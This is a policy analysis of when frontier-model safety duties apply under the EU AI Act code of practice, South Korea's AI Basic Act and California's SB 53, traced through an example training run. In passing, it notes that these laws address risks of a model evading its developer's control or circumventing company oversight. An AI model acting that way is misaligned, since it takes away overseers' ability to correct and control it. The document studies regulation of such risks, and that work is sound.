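In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's powers over models took effect. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the act will take full effect in 2028.

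The amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. In Chapter V, it replaced only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code by a formal legal act, giving it general validity across the EU. The legislators removed that power because a code has limited legal effect and does not create a presumption that developers who follow it comply with the law. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and developers can still rely on one that passes. The European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still contains the two-week deadline and the wording about a threshold that a model will meet.

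Outside Chapter V, the amendment strengthened the AI Office's control over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, examine records and question staff. The new powers concern the finished system, so they do not establish what the Office may do about a model still in training.

The AI Office began using its powers over general-purpose models soon after it received them. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests.

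## The EU code of practice: when systemic risk must be assessed

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't say when. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a schedule in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter requires developers to examine four risks for every such model and to look for others. The four are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model.

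Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed it as an adequate voluntary way to show compliance with the act.

### Who has signed, and what other companies must show

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list was shorter than in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, but the largest companies had stayed on it. A company can sign or withdraw at any time.

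Many signatories do not develop models with systemic risk, so the schedule applies to far fewer than 21 companies. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would cover about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

Meta declined to sign the code, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. No major Chinese developer has signed either. The AI Act still binds these companies if they place models on the EU market, and they must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, the code is the standard even for them. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which they compare their own measures with those in the code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI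 Office knows less about how they comply.

### The safety framework

A signatory must first write its safety framework and then confirm it, which means getting every approval its internal rules require. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model under Article 52, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The second deadline falls earlier only if the signatory releases the model less than six weeks after the notification. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

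The company that decided on 20 April to train the example model had until 4 May to notify the Commission. If it used all that time, its framework is due on 1 June, the day training starts. A company that finishes its compute estimate only on the first day of training has two weeks to notify and another four to confirm the framework. If it uses all six weeks, it confirms the framework 42 days into a 56-day run, after training has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP. These deadlines matter most for a company's first model with systemic risk, because one framework covers all of a company's models and an established developer will already have one.

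In the framework, the developer describes how it will test its models during development and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do and outline the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The AI Office therefore gets a forecast of dangerous abilities, which the Article 52 notice does not provide.

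### Lighter evaluations at trigger points

During development, signatories run what the code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points. These trigger points determine when a model is tested and are separate from the triggers that make a law apply. The evaluations can be automated and need not meet the code's full scientific standards. If the results are worrying, the signatory must broaden its assessment or carry out a full one early.

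The developer chooses the trigger points and must describe and justify them in its framework. The code suggests defining them by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute a model uses to answer questions, or "affordances", such as the tools it can operate. These are only examples, so a developer could also use a measure of capability, which isn't listed, such as a score on an automated test. The code requires the choice to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum number of evaluations or maximum interval between them.

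That leaves a wide range of possible schedules. If the developer of the example model tests it at 10^25 FLOP and again each time its compute doubles, the evaluations fall on the 5th, 10th, 19th and 38th days of training. If the developer tests every four weeks, they fall on the 28th day and at the end of training. If the developer schedules evaluations by development stage, it might run none until pre-training is complete.

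Each measure can also miss increases in risk. A schedule based on training compute would miss a model that becomes more dangerous because its developer connects it to new tools or lets it reason for longer. Assessments at fixed dates would eventually catch this, but the model could change a great deal between them. A careful developer would combine several measures, though the code does not require this.

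OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that OpenAI wrote under the code. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but its description of the process gives no compute levels or intervals, so outsiders cannot tell from the summary when OpenAI tests a model in training. The summary is more specific about the period before release, when OpenAI runs a set of scalable evaluations that indicate whether a model may have reached a new risk tier. The processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally. The unredacted version that goes to the AI Office may contain more detail.

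### The full assessment and the decision to proceed

A signatory must complete a full assessment before placing a model on the market. It identifies the risks and analyses each one, using state-of-the-art evaluations and estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the process again. It can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

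The decision depends on the tiers in the framework. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the highest cyber tier if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around its safeguards.

Under the code, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This goes much further than Executive Order 14110, which only required developers to report. If a model fails the signatory's own criteria, the signatory must withhold or restrict its release, or withdraw it if it is already on the market.

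For a new model, however, the only fixed deadline for the full assessment is when the model is placed on the market. Suppose the example model finishes training on 26 July and its developer uses it internally until launching it on 1 December. The requirement that risks be acceptable applies during those four months, because the code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer. But the developer can leave the full assessment until November unless a lighter evaluation or an incident raises concern.

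### Outside evaluators and the exception for similar models

For the full assessment, a signatory must engage qualified outside evaluators, financially and operationally independent of it, in addition to its own team. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and testing methods, so a developer can argue that a particular test needs less. This figure applies to evaluation teams in general, and a separate provision extends the same standard of time and access to outside evaluators. To have 20 business days before a launch on 1 December, they would need to start in early November.

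Evaluators should also receive relevant information, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few safeguards. Testing that version is useful because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can mask what it would do if someone removed the safeguards.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if it searches early and still finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can also skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which it judges separately for each risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different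 way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

This exception suits smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model. A new flagship should rarely qualify, since it is usually meant to outperform the previous one. The exception's weak point is the choice of reference model, which must normally have completed the full assessment but doesn't need to if it was released before the chapter's publication in July 2025, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

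### The model report and the permitted delay

The signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the market. The report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It contains the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The signatory must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months.

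A signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, but it must still send an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the signatory's reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a more efficient training method. The test results and samples can follow in the full report. If a model is released on 1 December, the AI Office might therefore not receive this evidence until 22 December.

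A developer can submit its report on launch day and still be on time, so the code does not guarantee the AI Office time to review it before release. The code also does not provide for the Office to approve the report. The public may see less than the Office does, because signatories must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Monitoring, updates and reviews after release

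After releasing a model, the developer monitors it until withdrawing it from the market. Monitoring can include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, or watching public forums for signs of misuse. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can publish what they find. If they follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

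The developer must complete a new full assessment and update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. A serious incident or near miss can also trigger this requirement, even if it involved another company's similar model. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, ranging from two to 15 days.

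If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before it offers the changed version to customers. If an event outside its control triggers the update, it must finish them within "a reasonable amount of time". Once it has confirmed an updated report, it must send the report to the AI Office within five business days.

A signatory must also update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months after launch. Each update requires another full assessment, so it normally involves outside evaluators again. The signatory can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will be released in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. A company that replaces its leading model every few months may seldom have to write one.

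The developer must review the framework every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that it is not following the framework. In the review, the developer checks whether the framework suits the models it expects to develop over the next year, and records any departures from the framework. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

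### Developers judging their own models

Under this schedule, a developer sets its own trigger points and risk tiers, runs many of the tests, selects the outside evaluators, and decides whether the results are acceptable. A company that wants to release a model before its competitors has a commercial interest in each of these choices.

The code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. OpenAI's public summary of its framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since manipulation can depend on how a model reaches large numbers of people, but it means that much of the assessment happens after the public has access.

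The code's main check on developers is that they must justify their choices to the AI Office, which can challenge them. The Office sees the full framework and the full report, and it has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Mätzler reported that its first information requests included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The code also divides responsibility within the company. For example, a developer can comply by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these roles.

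These checks are stronger after release than before it. During training, the AI Office can read the developer's plan, but it does not routinely receive the results of the lighter evaluations and would need staff to request them. In 2025 the chapter's drafters called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

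### The objection that the code reaches too far into development

Some companies complain instead that the code is too demanding. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The best legal support for this view is the narrow reading of Article 55, under which its duties start only when a model is placed on the market. On that reading, the code exceeds the Act by including lighter evaluations during training and a commitment to stop developing a model whose risks are unacceptable.

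The European Commission replies that the code is voluntary and adds nothing to the act's obligations. But the Commission also encourages companies that have not signed the code to measure themselves against it, so its voluntary status is less reassuring than it sounds. The claim that the code adds no obligations assumes the broad reading of Article 55, which no court has confirmed.

The practical burden during development is easier to defend. A developer can automate the lighter evaluations, choose when to run them and reuse the results. Many companies had also promised similar work before they had to do it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies, including Meta, had published safety policies with commitments to test whether models were approaching dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic described the code's frameworks as building on its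 own policy. The freedom over timing leaves room for self-serving choices, but it also makes the schedule easier to follow, so the burden is a weak basis for the complaint about overreach, at least for the largest developers.

It has more force for companies behind the frontier. The drafters wrote the chapter for a handful of developers but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a fast and reliable way to contest the classification. The threshold has not changed, so a company whose model is well behind the leaders must still get an exemption from the Commission or comply with the same Article 55 duties as the leading developers.

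## South Korea's AI Basic Act: safety duties once training compute passes a threshold

The safety duties in Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act apply only to systems that pass a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and meet two other conditions. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 under the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology).

Most of the act promotes the AI industry, with 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry and only six on what companies must do (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, but officials presented South Korea's safety duties as a world first, as *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported (Jie, 2026).

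### The three conditions

Article 32 leaves the threshold to an enforcement decree, a presidential regulation that fills in the act's details. According to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a system falls under Article 32 only if it meets all three of the decree's conditions. Its cumulative training compute must be at least 10^26 FLOP, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. Some English accounts, including Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, mistakenly give the threshold in operations per second.

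The Korean threshold is a strict requirement, whereas the EU's only creates a presumption. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside Article 32 however dangerous it is. A model above the threshold may also fall outside the article if it does not meet all the other conditions.

Those other conditions are much harder to apply than a numerical threshold. A model that uses the most advanced technology at launch may be well behind the leading models two years later, and the conditions do not make clear whether its developer's duties would then end.

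### What Article 32 requires

A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. The company doesn't need the ministry's approval to train or release a model. Unlike Article 55 of the EU AI Act, Article 32 doesn't separately require companies to protect model weights from theft.

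The act leaves the detailed methods to a ministerial notice. The ministry included a draft safety notice in the rules it proposed in September 2025. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarised those rules. The ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, so for at least the first seven months under the act, companies had a duty to submit results but no final rules on how to do so. The ministry had issued guidelines on the safety duties, but these are not binding.

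Much of the public detail about the August draft comes from a critic, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. According to BSA (2026), the draft would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would have to describe its initial response within seven days of that report and, within 15 days of it, explain the cause, the scale of the harm and its plan to prevent a recurrence.

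BSA called these deadlines too short and asked for the 24 hours to start only once a company has confirmed an incident. The draft doesn't specify whether a suspected incident is enough to start the clock. The objection is strongest for the final report, because a company may need more than 15 days to find out why a complex system failed. The 24-hour deadline for the first report is easier to defend if the company only has to tell the ministry that an incident has happened.

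The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk materialises, or serious harm to public safety occurs, because of a malfunction or a similar cause. The theft of a model's weights would probably not count unless it led to further harm. The EU's AI Office treats the theft itself as a serious incident.

### When the duty starts

Unlike the EU, South Korea does not require early notice. Its decree counts compute that a developer has already used, so a company that is only planning a run of 10^26 FLOP has no obligations to the ministry yet. The rules are less clear about what happens once the company has used that much compute.

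The duties could start as early as when training compute reaches the threshold. The example model, which starts training on 1 June, reaches it on 17 July, nine days before training ends and after using five-sixths of its total compute. The main argument for this date is that Article 32 covers the whole life of a system, and a company can reduce some training risks only during training. BSA reads the article as including the development and training stages. In the Korean version of its submission, BSA (2026) quotes a draft definition of risk that also refers to the whole life cycle.

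But Article 32 covers a system only if it also meets conditions other than compute. In BSA's translation, the system must be "constructed and operated" with the most advanced technology, and a model still in training is hardly in operation. It is also difficult to judge how widely a model could cause harm before anyone has tested the finished version. A developer could therefore argue that its model meets the conditions only after training, perhaps when staff begin to rely on it.

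*AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, describes a still later start. It summarises the act as applying when a company provides high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, the last being the usual name for systems covered by Article 32. The act's definition of an AI developer supports this reading, because it refers to someone who develops AI and provides it. On this reading, the duty for the example model would start at its launch on 1 December, 137 days after it passed the threshold, or later if Koreans get access later.

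The act's territorial reach makes the later date more plausible for foreign companies. The act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and a training run in Texas is unlikely to affect either before people in Korea can use the model. A company training a model in Korea could not make this argument, so its duties might begin months earlier than those of an American competitor.

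Other parts of the rules suggest that Article 32's duties start earlier. Article 33 requires companies to check whether a product is high-impact AI before they provide it, whereas Article 32 does not mention provision. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree also exempted AI used only for a company's internal business from the transparency duties. The three conditions for Article 32 contain no such exemption, so a model in internal use might be covered. This is weak evidence, though, because the drafters may not have considered the question.

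The date on which results are due also cannot establish when the safety duties begin, because the duty to do the work must start before its results are due. Article 32 itself sets no date for submission.

The most workable reading is that the ministry can enforce Article 32 once a company provides the system in Korea, and then ask how the company handled risks at every stage, including training. A developer that had assessed nothing before launch would have little to submit. However, the text does not rule out an earlier start, and neither the ministry nor a court appears to have settled the point. The safest course for a foreign company is to assess its compliance before launch, as the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* tells American firms to do.

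### Later training and modified models

The draft notice would count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Later training could therefore take a model over the threshold. A company could exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities, but the draft does not define that phrase.

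The draft would also bind any company that brings a system under Article 32 by substantially modifying it. If a Korean company downloaded a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and trained it further with 6 × 10^24, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. If the modified system also met the other two conditions, the Korean company would have all the duties in Article 32 and the original developer would have none.

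BSA objects that a company that modifies a model often cannot see the original training data or test results, and so cannot assess risks from the original training. It wants the company's duties limited to the risks of its own modification. That would be fairer to the company but would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for most of the model's training. It might be better to have the modifying company assess the finished system, which it can do without knowing how someone else built the original.

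BSA also wants the duties to attach to models (the underlying technology) rather than systems (the finished applications). One model can be part of hundreds of applications, each with a different provider. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won complained more broadly that the act did not make clear who had which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

### High-impact AI and labelling

Two other sets of duties in the act do not depend on training compute, although news reports often discuss them together with Article 32.

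Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends mainly on how a company uses it. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) gives the lawyer Lee Keun-woo's account of the test. A company first checks whether the use falls in a listed area, such as health care, nuclear facilities, hiring or loan decisions. It then considers how serious the effects could be and how much a person really controls the outcome. In hiring, for example, software that corrects spelling in applications differs from software that ranks the applicants. The company must make this assessment before providing the product and can ask the ministry to confirm the result.

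A small model that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-impact AI, while a model trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP may not be. A system can also fall into both categories, in which case both sets of duties apply. Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users, provide for human supervision and be able to explain the main criteria behind its results.

The transparency duties in Article 31 require companies to tell users that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and to label generated content. These duties apply when the product or its output reaches users, whatever the size of the model.

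### The grace period and fines

The government has said it will wait at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later, before investigating or fining companies. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for cases of serious harm. Lee points out that the delay applies to penalties and not to the duties, so a company that ignored Article 32 in 2026 would still have broken the law.

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the EU's maximum is hundreds of times higher. If a company breaches Article 32, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. Foreign companies above a certain size can also be fined for failing to appoint a representative in Korea. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and the order to change or stop its conduct is the more serious threat.

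### Whether the threshold catches any model

According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, the government believed no existing model met the conditions when the act took effect. Yet Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above the compute threshold. The government may have thought such models failed one of the other conditions, or it may have lacked confirmed figures, since developers rarely publish training compute. The ministry does not appear to have named a covered model since. In mid-November 2026, 김 explained the three conditions without identifying any system that met them.

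Civil society groups had predicted this problem when the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025. They called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies complained that it would damage their competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min had criticised the September draft similarly in the title of an opinion piece, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the Washington technology think tank ITIF criticised the threshold for a different reason, calling compute thresholds a blunt tool and saying the government should judge how systems perform instead.

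The ministry said it had considered the progress of the technology and foreign rules, including the American figure of 10^26. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said South Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus". This is a reasonable defence of a cautious first step, and a high threshold also spares smaller Korean developers the duties. But this defence does not resolve the complaint about capable models that need less compute. The EU can designate such a model, whereas the Korean ministry would first have to change the decree.

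Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other members introduced a bill on 3 August that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Although Article 32 was already in force, the sponsors argued that the act has no adequate safety regime for such models. A ministry working group has also been reviewing the act since March 2026. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still the right criterion.

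## California's SB 53: a standing safety framework, a report at deployment and summaries of internal use

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as South Korea's decree. A company comes under the Californian law when it starts training a model it intends to take past that figure, but it doesn't have to notify anyone of the run. A large developer must keep a safety framework published at all times, publish a report on each new model by the day of deployment, and regularly send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

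### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Computing power used for reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run counts towards the total.

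A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or "initiated the training" of one, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. The intention to use it counts only once training has begun. The company in the example becomes a frontier developer when its training run starts on 1 June, more than six weeks before the model passes 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 would have covered the same company as soon as it planned the run.

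A business that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it probably doesn't become a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition refers to computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. The text leaves some doubt, since it also counts the computing power for the original training run together with that for later changes to "a preceding foundation model". South Korea's draft notice, by contrast, could make such a business responsible for the whole system.

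Most of the law's demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can give an outside laboratory several weeks to test a model without deploying it. It is less clear whether a trial with business customers counts as deployment. The developer might describe the customers' feedback as evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if they were using the model for their ordinary work.

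### The framework as a standing duty

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, the state laws' name for a safety framework. This duty applies for as long as the company is a large frontier developer, whatever stage its models have reached. There is no grace period for a company that has just become one. If the example model is its developer's first frontier model and the developer has enough revenue, the framework must be in place on 1 June.

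The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The list doesn't include large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU code. An unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk because the definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

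The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and tests for thresholds of dangerous capability, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The EU code, by contrast, requires measurable risk tiers.

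The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and justify the change four weeks later, although the report due at release might reveal the change sooner.

### Deciding to deploy or to use a model extensively inside the company

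One of the ten subjects is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". SB 53 therefore covers a decision made after training and before release. If the developer of the example model uses it extensively inside the company as soon as training ends, the review would take place in late July, four months before the launch. The developer must also describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight.

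How much this achieves depends on what the company writes in its framework. The law doesn't define "extensively", so a developer could decide that a trial with fifty engineers doesn't count. The law also doesn't forbid using or deploying a model that does badly in the review, unless the company has promised in its framework to hold such a model back.

### The report at deployment

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its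 framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers customarily publish with a new model.

A company can publish the report when it opens access. The state gets no advance copy and doesn't approve the launch. The report can be due before the general public has access, because supplying the model to one customer counts as deployment. If the developer of the example model sells access to a single bank in October, its report is due in October rather than in December.

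The developer must explain in its framework how it decides when it has changed a model enough to need a new report. This gives the developer considerable control over how often it reports, since companies now change their models frequently between major releases.

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

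### Summaries of internal use

Before a model's release, the state's main regular source of information is the confidential summaries that large frontier developers must send to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). These summarise "any assessment" a developer has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The developer must send them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies to Cal OES in writing. The text does not require Cal OES to agree to the schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the secure portal through which the office receives the summaries. On a three-month schedule, at least one summary would fall due during the four months between the end of the example model's training and its launch.

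The word "any" is a weakness. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that a reporting duty that depends on a risk assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use and to follow that description, but the developer could still commit to very little.

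The law exempts the summaries from California's public records act and limits access to officials with a specific need to know. It expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employee reports with the federal government, but that permission doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The legislature's concern that publication could threaten public safety is a good reason to withhold the summaries from the public, but a poor reason to withhold them from federal security agencies. Arnold and Llerena argue that assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that these assessments are much less useful if they stay within one state agency.

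### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Many developers had safety policies before 2026, but they could depart from them without breaking any law written for frontier models. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." It also faces one if it doesn't publish or send a required document, doesn't report a critical safety incident by the deadline, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation.

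The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for failures to follow the framework. A company that honestly but wrongly announces that it followed its framework might escape a penalty for the announcement and still owe one for the breach.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Attorney General can easily show that a developer skipped a particular test it had promised to run before every release, but would find it much harder to prove a breach if the developer had promised only "appropriate" testing. Competitors, researchers and journalists can criticise a vague framework, but the law gives the Attorney General little basis for demanding a better one.

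The fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, while the EU can fine up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. SB 53 doesn't define how violations are counted, so a safeguard missing for 100 days might be one violation or many. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that deploys a frontier model without a transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

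Employees can help the Attorney General discover breaches that outsiders cannot see. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. If they have reasonable cause to report a violation, or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or a federal authority, no frontier developer may stop them or punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. These protections apply during training and internal use as well as after release.

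### SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with duties that began earlier in development. State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced it. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

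The developer of the example model would have needed all its initial safeguards in place by 1 June. SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework on that date, but lets the developer choose the safeguards in it.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

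Business groups welcomed Newsom's veto. The head of the California Chamber of Commerce said in a statement that the bill would have stifled innovation. Eight of the state's members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto it and called the risks it addressed "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for responsible rules.

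Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models. His point about high-risk settings is less persuasive for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous however its usual customers use it. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in the duties it imposes, and Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds should trigger only light obligations supports that change.

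### The choice of transparency

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their working group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and in July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow it (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to the act's findings, major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Requiring them to publish was therefore a modest step, and it left the design of safety measures to the companies, which had most of the technical knowledge.

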